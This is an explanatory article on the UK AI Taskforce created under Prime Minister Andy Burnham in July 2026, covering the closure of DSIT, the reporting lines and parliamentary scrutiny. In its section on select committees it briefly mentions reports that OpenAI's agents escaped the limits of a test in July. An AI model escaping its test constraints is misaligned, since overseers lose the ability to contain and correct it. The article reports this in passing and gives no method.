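# The UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, launched in July 2026

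## How the centre of British government works

The AI Taskforce is the unit of the British government that directs and carries out its strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, leads it. On 24 July 2026 the government announced that Lord Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser who had resigned as science minister that week, would chair it. The Cabinet Office issued the announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), jointly with Narayan and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The Taskforce's stated aims were to transform public services and to bring growth and prosperity to the whole country. By then Burnham had been Prime Minister for four days and had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy since 2023, and moved AI strategy into his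 own office.

Most of the British government's staff, money and legal powers are not with the Prime Minister, which helps explain why the move matters.

### No 10, the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the departments

A department is a ministry responsible for a particular field, such as health, defence or transport. It employs the civil servants and spends the budget for that field, and the minister who heads it holds the powers that Acts of Parliament create. Even a young department can have a large budget. DSIT was three years old when it closed, and its research and development budget for 2025–26 was £13.9 billion, more than three times what the Department for Business and Trade spent in a year, according to a Chinese account of the closure, 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026).

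The Treasury is the finance ministry, run by the Chancellor of the Exchequer. It divides money among the departments at spending reviews, the next of which is due in 2027, and between reviews departments still need its approval for much of what they want to do. *Andy Burnham must sort out the centre of government on day one*, by Pope and Keenan of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the Treasury's unpopularity as "a design feature", since somebody has to refuse requests for money. It gives the example of "levelling up", Boris Johnson's programme for poorer regions. The programme's white paper was published in 2022, but the Treasury had already allocated the available funds elsewhere in the 2021 spending review.

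10 Downing Street, or No 10, is where the Prime Minister lives and works. The name also refers to the staff there: private secretaries, press officers, and advisers who set the direction of policy and check on its delivery. The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (the committee of senior ministers) and coordinates the other departments. It is also the administrative host of No 10, which is not itself a department. At the core of the Cabinet Office are the secretariats, teams of officials who broker agreement when departments disagree. The Cabinet Office has also accumulated many other functions, from civil service pensions to the compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. Thomas argues in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, another Institute for Government commentary, that this happened because nobody could find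 anywhere else to put them.

A Prime Minister works mostly through organisations that other people run. He chooses and can dismiss ministers, and he oversees the civil service, but the departments have the staff and budgets, and the Chancellor controls public spending. The Prime Minister is also First Lord of the Treasury, but that title survives from a seventeenth-century arrangement and does not put him in charge of the finance ministry.

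Commentators disagree about whether this is a fault. Pope and Keenan think it is. They argue that when a weak No 10 fails to set a strategy, the Treasury sets one by default through its spending decisions, and successive Prime Ministers respond by pulling more and more work into the centre, where it is done badly. They propose a proper department for the Prime Minister. Flinders (2024), in *Power with Purpose*, doubts that concentrating still more power in Whitehall (the central government departments) is a workable answer to the long-standing worry about a "hollow crown" at the centre of British government. Burnham largely sided with Pope and Keenan. His new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) combines No 10, a Manchester counterpart named No 10 North and the core of the Cabinet Office, and it houses the AI Taskforce.

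### Ministers, officials and chairs

A Secretary of State heads a department and is a full member of the Cabinet. Most Acts give powers simply to "the Secretary of State", and any holder of the title can use them. Holders take a separate oath or affirmation before the King. At the 21 July meeting of the Privy Council, the monarch's formal advisory body, Louise Haigh became First Secretary of State and twelve others, including Jonathan Reynolds (business and science) and Lisa Nandy (digital and culture), each became "one of His Majesty's Principal Secretaries of State" (Privy Council, 2026). Narayan became a privy counsellor at the same meeting, but not a Secretary of State.

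Narayan is a Minister of State, one rank below a Secretary of State, and the government's official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), says he "will attend Cabinet". A minister who attends Cabinet can argue a case at its meetings but is not a full member and usually does not run a department. Narayan's post is shared between the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which took over science from DSIT. A log of edits to *Ministerial Appointments* shows that the list placed him in the Cabinet Office and the culture department late on 20 July, and in the Cabinet Office and BIST by the following evening.

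Officials are politically neutral civil servants with their own hierarchy, and they stay when ministers leave. A permanent secretary runs each department and answers to Parliament for its spending. On 8 July 2026, Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, and Emran Mian, the permanent secretary, appeared together in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Twelve days later, Kendall was no longer in the government. A director general is one grade below a permanent secretary and runs a large block of a department's work, with directors and their teams underneath. The most senior official is the cabinet secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo, who also leads the OPMC.

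The appointed chair of a unit is outside both the ministerial and civil service hierarchies, and a Prime Minister can ask almost anyone to take the role. Because the chair is not a minister, they have no seat in the Cabinet and do not answer for the government in Parliament. They usually don't manage the officials or approve the spending either, so their influence depends on their reputation and their access to the Prime Minister. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, which gives him considerable influence for as long as Burnham takes an interest.

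### Reorganising by written statement

When a Prime Minister creates, merges or abolishes departments, or moves functions between them, civil servants call this a machinery of government change. The Prime Minister can do this without an Act of Parliament or a vote, then informs Parliament in a written statement, which goes into the official record without a speech or debate. Staff and budgets move over the following months. If an Act gives a power to a particular minister, a later legal order transfers it to another.

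Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, used the method repeatedly. A statement of 24 July 2024, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), told MPs that one ministry had changed its name a fortnight earlier, and moved responsibility for relations with the European Union from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office. In October 2025 Starmer gave the Cabinet Office overall charge of a new digital identity scheme, "effective immediately", in a statement of two short paragraphs published in UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025). Burnham moved the policy out again nine months later. In April 2026 Starmer reported that management of a national security fund had already moved from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Statements* (2026). All three changes gave the Cabinet Office new responsibilities, a habit that Pope and Keenan criticise.

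The one hard legal limit is the Ministerial and Other Salaries Act 1975, which allows no more than 21 Secretaries of State at a time. This limit constrained Theresa May in 2016, according to Dunton (2025), a history of these reorganisations in the trade magazine *Civil Service World*. May wanted two new departments to handle Britain's exit from the European Union, each with its own Secretary of State. To stay within the limit, an existing department had to close, and the energy and climate department was abolished.

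Other checks on a Prime Minister's power to restructure government are weak. The Institute for Government has recommended that Prime Ministers should have to produce a business case and cost estimate beforehand, and that Parliament should vote on substantial restructures, but neither is required today. Committees of MPs can ask questions, but usually after the event. The Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026) was dated 22 July, the day after the written statement.

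The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits. Dunton cites the institute's figure of about £15 million up front for a new policy department or a mid-sized merger. The institute also estimated up to £34 million in lost work, based on a fifth of the staff being a fifth less productive for ten months. That is only about 4 per cent of a department's output over the period, but the disruption often lasts longer. The merger of the Foreign Office with the international development department in 2020 took more than two years and cost at least £24.7 million, not counting disruption or the effect on morale. Pope and Keenan give the highest figure, £175 million for the Department for Work and Pensions, which still exists. The Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which Gordon Brown created in 2007 largely to get an ally back into the Cabinet, closed within two years, before it had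 finished aligning its employees' pay.

### What a taskforce is

In British government, a taskforce is a unit that a minister, often the Prime Minister, sets up for one job, usually with a mix of civil servants and outsiders. No Act defines the term, and a taskforce has no legal powers. It cannot make regulations, and it relies on its host department's powers and budget to sign contracts and spend money.

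A taskforce is attractive because it can work quickly and report directly to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office named as its model the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK and, in its view, showed that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can get exceptional results. The idea predates Burnham's government. Parallel Parliament's *Public Bodies* (2026) records that in April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked Starmer's government whether it still meant to set up teams on the Vaccine Taskforce model for the Prime Minister's priorities, and whether a new accountability framework for departments would apply to them. The accountability question matters because a permanent secretary answers to Parliament for a department's money, and a taskforce has to rely on departments for that accountability as well as for everything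 else it needs.

People who study Whitehall disagree about how much the centre should do, even within the Institute for Government. Tim Durrant, a programme director there, told Dunton that anything affecting the whole of government has to be run from No 10 and the Cabinet Office. He cited the department that May set up for leaving the European Union, whose officials met with resentment when they tried to direct other departments. Thomas wants the centre to do only what nobody else can do and to delegate the rest. Durrant's argument covers AI strategy, since every department has a stake in it. The Taskforce's remit also includes getting hospitals or job centres to use AI in their ordinary work, which Thomas would probably leave to the departments.

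A taskforce is also easy to close, and the AI Taskforce's purpose is not written into law. Patrick Diamond, a former head of policy planning in No 10, and Vijay Luthra, a former civil servant, argue in Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* that No 10 North, which also lacks this protection, should have its purpose written into law so that it can survive a change of Prime Minister.

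### July 2026, day by day

Burnham became Prime Minister on Monday 20 July 2026, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that King Charles III asked him to form a government that day. Accounts of when he took office differ by a day, probably because he took the oath as First Lord of the Treasury and announced his reorganisation on the Tuesday. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026) correctly called the Tuesday his first full day in office, but the headline shortened this to "first day in post".

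- **Thursday 16 July.** Burnham became leader of the Labour Party, by the date in his official biography. He gave his first speech as leader on the Friday, as PBS reported.
- **Friday 17 July.** The *Financial Times* reported that Burnham was considering closing DSIT; the date is from 虎嗅网. Ingham (2026), in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*, summarised the report: officials were to draw up plans for dividing the department's work between the business and culture ministries. Burnham was also thought to want an AI minister at Cabinet level.
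- **Saturday 18 July.** Two industry bodies, techUK and Startup Coalition, published an open letter against the closure, according to The Stack (2026). They called it "the wrong change at the wrong time".
- **Monday 20 July.** Burnham took office. That morning nobody had yet signed off the plans, DIGIT reported. Kendall and Vallance both left their posts during the day, as Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026) recorded. The government published its first list of ministers at 18:15 and was still adding names after eleven at night. DSIT's fate came out through a job title: Reynolds was returning as business secretary with science in his brief, and Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, had the story that evening.
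- **Tuesday 21 July.** The new ministers took their oaths. In the Lords, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, peers questioned ministers about the disruption to AI strategy. That afternoon Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, made the written statement on Burnham's behalf. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported its contents, among them the end of DSIT, the creation of the OPMC and a new AI Taskforce inside it. Where possible the changes took practical effect the same day.
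- **Wednesday 22 July.** The government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, with the list of transfers. It promised the Taskforce the support of a prime ministerial adviser on AI. There was no mention of a chair.
- **Friday 24 July.** At 14:20 the Cabinet Office announced that the Taskforce would have one, and that it would be Vallance.

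## What the AI Taskforce is and who runs it

The government has described the Taskforce's job mainly in two short documents, the fact sheet of 22 July 2026 and the announcement of 24 July. They cover its purpose and reporting lines, but not its size, budget or how long it will last.

### The remit

The Cabinet Office said the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" is "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". Its role in implementation is unusual, since Whitehall normally leaves most of that work to departments. The Taskforce has broad aims for public services and growth, and the more specific job of leading AI adoption across the public sector. That could mean doctors using AI to write up consultations, or job centre staff using it to search the benefit rules.

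Neither document lists safety or the regulation of AI companies among the Taskforce's aims. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, moved into the OPMC in the same reorganisation, but the government did not describe it as part of the Taskforce. Narayan came closest to mentioning safety in the announcement, where he spoke of using AI to "secure our country". In September, Jade Leung gave up her post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and became Security Advisor to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

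It is hard to tell who is responsible for AI adoption, because the Taskforce shares the work with other teams. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office leads on adoption "across the Civil Service", meaning the staff of departments and their agencies. The Taskforce covers the whole public sector, which also includes nurses, teachers, police officers and council workers. Since the Taskforce is in the OPMC, which includes the core of the Cabinet Office, the two statements may describe the same job. But the Cabinet Office had already begun to build another team. On 7 July, two weeks before the Taskforce existed, Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, described an advertisement for a director to lead on "championing, coordinating and tracking" AI adoption across departments. The director would report to Jerome Glass, the director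 general of the Future Civil Service reform programme, and work closely with Romeo and Leung. If the recruitment went ahead on those terms, two director generals at the centre of government now have AI adoption in their briefs.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds government's online services and sets standards for them, is in a different department. It began in the Cabinet Office, and Starmer moved it to DSIT in 2024. Burnham moved it to the culture department (DCMS) and AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. According to the fact sheet, DCMS will continue "to drive the modernisation of government and public services" through GDS, which is close to what the Taskforce is for. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* quotes Angela Hilton, who used to lead product work at GDS and saw "just no common ground" between it and DCMS. She was also worried about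 colleagues who had "belonged to 3 departments in as many years". Her complaint was about GDS, but the split is awkward for the Taskforce too, because many of the people who know how to build software for government now work for a different Secretary of State.

### Who reports to whom

| Person | Post | Connection with the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Vallance reports to him |
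| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State | Gives political leadership to the OPMC, where the Taskforce sits |
| Dame Antonia Romeo | Cabinet secretary | Heads the OPMC; the Taskforce reports to her |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI | Leads the Taskforce, which reports to him |
| Lord Vallance | Chair | Reports directly to Burnham |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general | Runs the Taskforce day to day |
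| Vacant since the end of September | Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Supports the Taskforce |

The Taskforce reports to both Romeo and Narayan, a common arrangement in the British government. Ministers decide policy but do not hire, promote or dismiss civil servants, so a senior official normally answers to a minister on policy and to a more senior official on everything else. For example, Ilott would ask Narayan whether the government wants AI in job centres, but would go to Romeo for another fifty staff.

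Haigh's position is less clear. *Ministerial Appointments* also lists her as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and Minister for the Cabinet Office, which makes her the department's senior minister. Baroness Smith said in the written statement to Parliament that Haigh was expected to give the OPMC political leadership, as Markson reported. The Cabinet Office wrote only that the Taskforce would be "based with" Haigh, and did not include her in the Taskforce's reporting line. She outranks Narayan, so she can presumably step in when she wants to.

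Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, not through any of them. He can tell Burnham that the Taskforce is going wrong, but nothing in the published arrangements lets him instruct Ilott to fix it. Narayan leads a unit whose chair does not report to him. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) quotes Narayan promising to work with Vallance with the "urgency and importance" of the Vaccine Taskforce. There is no sign that the two men disagree, but Burnham would have to settle any dispute between them.

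On 10 August, seventeen days after the announcement about Vallance, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ilott as the official in charge. *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, his official biography from before the move, shows that he had run the AI group at DSIT since August 2025 and was responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities", the government's term for the economic side of AI policy. He was also a founding director of AISI.

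Before that, Ilott worked mostly at the centre of government. He was a researcher at the Institute for Government, then a civil servant working on Brexit from 2017 to 2020. During the pandemic he led the strategy team of the Covid-19 Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated pandemic policy (separate from the Vaccine Taskforce). Later he was deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister and led the domestic affairs team in No 10's private office. This experience is useful for a role that requires getting other departments to act.

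### Narayan's two departments

Narayan entered Parliament in 2024 as the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales. Until July 2026 he was a junior minister at DSIT, where he covered AI and online safety under Liz Kendall. *Kanishka Narayan*, a profile by the parliamentary monitoring company Dods Political Intelligence, suggests that Kendall made the public-interest case for the government's AI policy while Narayan "became more closely associated with AI growth, capability and adoption". On 20 July he gave up online safety and became the first Minister of State with a brief for AI alone. Dods treats this as a gain in focus, because online safety had mattered less to his political identity. His association with growth and adoption matches the Taskforce's remit.

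*Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Narayan calling Burnham's invitation to attend Cabinet "a sign of his deep commitment to AI's importance". "Cabinet-level" is a little generous, since Narayan is not a full member and can attend only as long as the Prime Minister wants him to. But attending lets him hear other ministers' plans and object while those plans can still change. At DSIT he had to rely on Kendall to do that.

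His post also belongs to two departments. He is responsible for the Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, and BIST connects him with science, innovation and business policy. According to *Oli Tao*, a profile published by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, Tao is the senior private secretary for AI to both Narayan and Jonathan Reynolds, the Secretary of State at BIST. Tao used to lead on AI and copyright policy at DSIT. A private secretary manages the papers and meetings that reach a minister, so with Tao working for both men, they should at least see the same advice.

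The arrangement also suggests that Reynolds has kept an interest in AI, even though responsibility for the strategy went to the Cabinet Office. That could help the Taskforce, because BIST has the business and research programmes that an AI growth policy would need. It also means that Narayan has to satisfy two senior ministers in different departments, Haigh and Reynolds.

### The vacant adviser's post

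The government promised the Taskforce the support of a prime ministerial adviser on AI, a post Leung already held. The previous adviser, Matt Clifford, had left for personal reasons at the end of July 2025, and Starmer's government announced Leung as his replacement about two weeks later. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that Leung had been governance lead at OpenAI before moving to AISI, where she was chief technology officer. She kept that job and divided her time between AISI and No 10. According to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, she would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary, a post that has since ceased to exist along with DSIT.

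Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances at the end of September 2026, ten weeks after the Taskforce launched. The Cabinet Office said a new adviser would follow "in due course".

Three weeks later Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*, describes a job in No 10's policy unit, the group of advisers who work on the Prime Minister's own policies. The adviser would prepare for the effects of AI on jobs, amid concern about junior posts in professional services and the new graduates who would normally fill them, and would also advise on the most advanced AI systems and on AI in public services. This brief overlaps with the Taskforce's at several points. The adviser would work for Burnham rather than for Narayan or Ilott, and might check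 the Taskforce's proposals as often as support them.

By early December there was no public sign of an appointment. Until someone is appointed, Vallance's access to Burnham matters more, because he is the only remaining non-minister with a publicly documented channel to the Prime Minister on AI.

### What happens if a department refuses

To see who could overrule whom, suppose the Taskforce wants the Department of Health and Social Care to use an AI tool that drafts replies to letters from the public. The department tries it, finds too many mistakes and refuses to adopt it.

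Ilott would probably start with a director general in the health department. The two have the same grade and work for different organisations, so he could only try to persuade the director general. He might offer engineers, or money for more testing, if the Taskforce has any.

The government already has a system for checking departments' progress on technology. The head of Government Digital and Data, which oversees digital work across government, described it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The head chairs a Digital Executive Committee, supported by departments' chief digital and information officers. There are also "Digital Business Reviews" with permanent secretaries, which compare a department's progress with its commitments, including those from the spending review. A review would show the delay in introducing the tool if the health department had promised to introduce it,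 but would otherwise be of little use to Ilott. He would also need the digital function's help to use the reviews, because they are part of its system.

Next he could ask Romeo. As head of the civil service, she has authority over the permanent secretaries and chairs the forum where the heads of departments meet. She could tell the health department's permanent secretary that she expected better. But that official also works for the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, and answers to Parliament for the department's spending. A permanent secretary who thinks a project is poor value for money should ask the minister for a written direction before going ahead, and in this case only Cooper could sign it, not Romeo or Narayan.

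At this point the argument moves to ministers. Narayan could take it up with Cooper, who outranks him. Haigh could too, but her seniority as First Secretary of State gives her no power over another minister's department. Either could ask for a discussion in Cabinet or one of its committees, which now include one for AI. A collective decision there would bind Cooper, who would have to support it in public or resign. The Chancellor, John Healey, could also apply pressure by making the tool a condition of money that the health department wanted.

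Only Burnham could force the decision on his own, and Vallance could take it to him directly. Burnham could not sign the direction himself, so he would have to tell Cooper, the health secretary, to sign it and replace her if she refused. No Prime Minister is likely to sack a health secretary over software for answering letters. The Taskforce will therefore have to win most of its arguments at lower levels of government, and Vallance should take only the most important ones to Burnham.

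Hospitals would be harder still, because NHS trusts have their own boards and buy much of their own software. Cooper's agreement would not be enough to get a tool used on the wards. Local councils answer to their own voters. Most public sector workers are in bodies like these rather than in government departments, so "across the public sector" is a very large promise for a unit in the Cabinet Office.

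### Staff, money and plans

Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* said in July that the government "gave few details about the unit's remit", and few have been released since. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published terms of reference, which normally set out what a unit may do, who belongs to it and when it will end. There also seems to be no public budget, headcount or work programme, and no parliamentary answer that gives these details. Vallance's hours, pay (if any) and length of appointment are also unknown. Burnham also made him chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a partnership to develop the area between the two cities.

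Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that an urgent question in the Lords about DSIT's closure had put the government under pressure to clarify funding and strategy for AI and science.

The Taskforce's first staff and money probably came from DSIT. Responsibility for AI strategy and public sector adoption moved from there, as did Ilott, so much of his old group probably moved too. When functions change department, their budget normally moves with them. Parliament approves such transfers in the Supplementary Estimates, a revision of the year's spending plans usually published early in the new year. These may show how much DSIT transferred to the Cabinet Office, but they may not list the Taskforce separately. Any money beyond DSIT's old budgets would have to come from savings elsewhere or from the Treasury.

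The Cabinet Office is also changing its permanent secretary, the official who would normally answer for its spending. On 8 September the government announced that Cat Little would leave the post for a fixed five-year term at BIST, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little appointed as new Permanent Secretary* (2026). Little's successor will presumably become responsible for the Taskforce's money, unless the government gives that duty to Romeo as head of the OPMC.

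The missing work programme may matter more than the missing budget. There is no obvious point at which the Taskforce will have finished its job to "transform public services", whereas a unit that buys vaccines can count doses. Without published targets or dates, people outside government have little to judge the Taskforce by, and Ilott has no public commitment to cite when a department tells him it has other priorities.

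### Who can question the Taskforce in Parliament

Vallance sits in the House of Lords but cannot answer there for the Taskforce, because he is its chair and not a minister. He was a minister from July 2024 to July 2026, according to the dates in Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*, and peers could question him directly about science policy during that time. He can still speak in debates on AI, but a minister or government whip has to answer questions about the Taskforce, such as how much it has spent.

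MPs with questions about the taskforce would most obviously ask Narayan, who is an MP himself. They can send him written questions whenever the House is sitting, and ask him oral questions when his departments are scheduled for question time. They can also ask Haigh, or raise the taskforce with Burnham at the weekly Prime Minister's Questions.

Select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who examine a subject in detail, can press ministers for longer. On 4 September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and BIST. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee asked him for an update on several AI issues, beginning with reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. The letter also covered the governance of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. The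 committee, which used to scrutinise DSIT, was still working more than six weeks after the department closed, and it treated Narayan as the minister to ask.

Other committees also have grounds to scrutinise the Taskforce. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee covers the Cabinet Office, the Business and Trade Committee covers BIST, and the Public Accounts Committee can examine spending anywhere in government. With so many committees involved, there is some risk that each will leave the Taskforce to the others, or that several will ask Narayan for the same information.

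Ilott and Romeo can give evidence to any of these committees, but civil servants do so on behalf of ministers and do not give their own opinions on policy. Vallance would be freer to say what he thinks. A Commons committee can invite him but cannot make him attend, because he is a member of the Lords. If he came, he could decline to discuss his advice to Burnham, which governments usually treat as confidential.

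## The abolition of the science and technology department

Most of the AI Taskforce's responsibilities used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak created DSIT as Prime Minister in February 2023 to help make Britain a "global science and technology superpower" by 2030. Until then, the business department had run science policy and the culture department had run digital policy. Sunak put both under one Secretary of State. Dunlop's commentary for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, describes this as a rare example of a well-thought-out reorganisation. It joined related subjects, and businesses and scientists welcomed it.

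DSIT funded research and made policy on AI, telecoms and online safety. In 2024 it also became responsible for the government's own technology. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, moved GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds AI tools for government, into DSIT from the Cabinet Office, according to City AM. Companies could then ask one department about research grants, AI policy or selling software to the civil service. A member of the House of Lords, writing in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, described DSIT as a clear "route in" to government for technology firms.

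Dunlop admits the department had little influence over the rest of Whitehall at first, and the 2024 expansion made it hard to fill senior posts. But she thinks it had overcome its worst problems by 2026, when Burnham closed it.

### Where the functions went

Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. The table shows where the AI functions are now, along with some related ones.

| New home | AI functions | Other functions from DSIT |
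|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, including the OPMC (Louise Haigh) | AI strategy, public sector AI adoption, AISI | – |
| BIST (Jonathan Reynolds) | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies | Science and research funding, semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics |
| DCMS (Lisa Nandy) | GDS, including i.AI; the Government Chief AI Officer | Online safety, telecoms, cyber security, digital skills |
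| OPMC and the Treasury jointly | The AI Economics Institute | – |

DCMS also gained digital identity policy from the Cabinet Office. The AI Economics Institute, a research body, commissions outside research and is the main point of contact on the economics of AI for universities and AI companies, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*.

The fact sheet of 22 July suggested a simpler division, with AI at the centre of government, science in BIST and digital policy in DCMS. Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy gave a fuller account in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 September. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that, according to the letter, Reynolds would control AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The Cabinet Office is in charge of overall AI strategy,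 but BIST has kept a good deal of AI policy.

If the Taskforce decided that the north of England needed more data centres, it could write the plan but would need two departments to carry it out. BIST is responsible for AI infrastructure and attracting investors, and DCMS is responsible for broadband connections and cyber security policy. The data centres would also need electricity and planning permission.

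Public sector adoption has a similar problem. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, places the Government Chief AI Officer in GDS, under director general Emily Middleton. The official whose title sounds most like the Taskforce's job therefore works in another department, as do i.AI's engineers.

### The government's reasons

The government's main argument was that technology now affects too much of its work to be kept in one department. In the *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, it wrote that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all future industry, culture and public services. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, made the same case to the Lords on 21 July.

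Some experts supported the change. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to closure of DSIT* that Starmer had in effect asked DSIT to be the "department of pervasiveness", which he called a challenging job. The new structure spreads responsibility across departments and brings coordination into the Cabinet under the Prime Minister, which Lawrence thought sensible, though he said success would depend on execution. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, argued that AI affects every department from health to defence, and that only the centre of government can make the big trade-offs.

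These are good arguments for an AI unit near the Prime Minister but weaker ones for closing DSIT, since Burnham could have set up the Taskforce and left telecoms and research funding where they were. Dunlop thought that if Burnham doubted DSIT's ability to work effectively, he should have given it more backing.

City AM's sources gave another account of where the idea came from, saying that the decision began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that the decision "came from the cabinet secretary", and that civil servants at the centre had been annoyed since 2024 about losing a central function to DSIT. No 10 and DSIT declined to comment. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because GDS went to DCMS and not back to the Cabinet Office. The Institute of Directors, a membership body for company directors,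 complained in *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* that it was still unclear whom the government had consulted.

### The new centre

The idea for the OPMC predates the decision to close DSIT. In 2024 the Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government recommended a stronger organisation around the Prime Minister, and Markson reported that Burnham's new office carried out a key part of the commission's plan. Hannah White, the institute's chief executive, called the decision "long overdue" and said that Burnham's No 10 would be much better placed to deliver his priorities.

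The reorganisation was also meant to make the centre of government smaller as well as stronger. A new OneGov Delivery Agency is to manage services such as civil service pensions, recruitment, security vetting and the ministerial car service at arm's length. Burnham also moved several Cabinet Office teams to other departments. The equality office went to the housing and local government ministry, the Public Sector Fraud Authority to the Department for Work and Pensions, and the unit that screens foreign investment for security risks to BIST.

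No 10 North is the more unusual part of the plan, because the Treasury rarely loses economic policy to No 10. The government calls it "the engine room of devolution" and wants it to become the "dominant driver" of the economy. It takes local growth and devolution strategy from the housing ministry and local growth policy from the Treasury, although both will keep some functions in these areas. The Taskforce will have to work with No 10 North to bring the benefits of AI to the whole country, as Burnham has promised.

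The Cabinet Office gave up functions such as pensions and vetting to become more strategic, but it also took on AI strategy, public sector adoption of AI and the technical work of AISI. The institute's staff reacted differently to the two halves of the reorganisation, as White praised the OPMC while Dunlop called the end of DSIT a mistake. These positions are compatible, because a Prime Minister can have a strong office of his own and keep a science department.

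Dunlop also doubts that moving AI to the centre of government will do much to increase adoption. She notes that GDS spent years in the Cabinet Office and struggled to change how departments used technology from there.

### Objections and replies

Dame Chi Onwurah, a former technology professional who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that the split risked fragmenting policy and overloading departments that "may lack capacity" to give it enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). DCMS is the obvious example, because Nandy was already responsible for football, gambling, museums and the BBC, and now has broadband and cyber security as well.

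Anderson answered in the Lords that the changes would create "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", which stated the aim but left the question of capacity open. In August, Onwurah said that embedding technology policy across government "has merit", but that vital issues could slip down the agenda (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*).

Her committee soon had a small example of fragmentation. On 4 September it wrote to Narayan about AI safety and about ARIA, whose chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a job at the AI company Anthropic. Two weeks later, after Clifford had resigned as chair, McDonald (2026), the science minister at BIST, replied about ARIA and said that Narayan would answer separately on AI safety. Before July, both questions would have gone to DSIT.

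The three departments that had just divided science and technology between them also lost a committee where they could have settled their differences. In early September Burnham cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees from twelve to seven, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). He abolished the digital and technology committee, which had considered science and research and driven decisions on digital government. None of the seven had a specific brief for science or technology.

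On 21 July Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said it was essential that science should be "in no way a junior partner" in BIST. In the same statement, reproduced in the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, he asked Burnham and Reynolds to actively support the whole science system. Reynolds said in a BBC radio interview that science would be "at the forefront" of the department, and that combining research with business and trade would help Britain make more commercial use of its discoveries.

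Johnson disagreed. He told City AM that in a business department, science and AI would have to compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy, and would not "get a look-in". Dame Tamara Finkelstein, chief executive of the Royal Academy of Engineering, sided with Reynolds and expected the merger to improve coordination between research funders, government departments, industry and investors. Engineers may gain more from the merger than basic researchers, whose work can take decades to produce anything a business department would count as a result.

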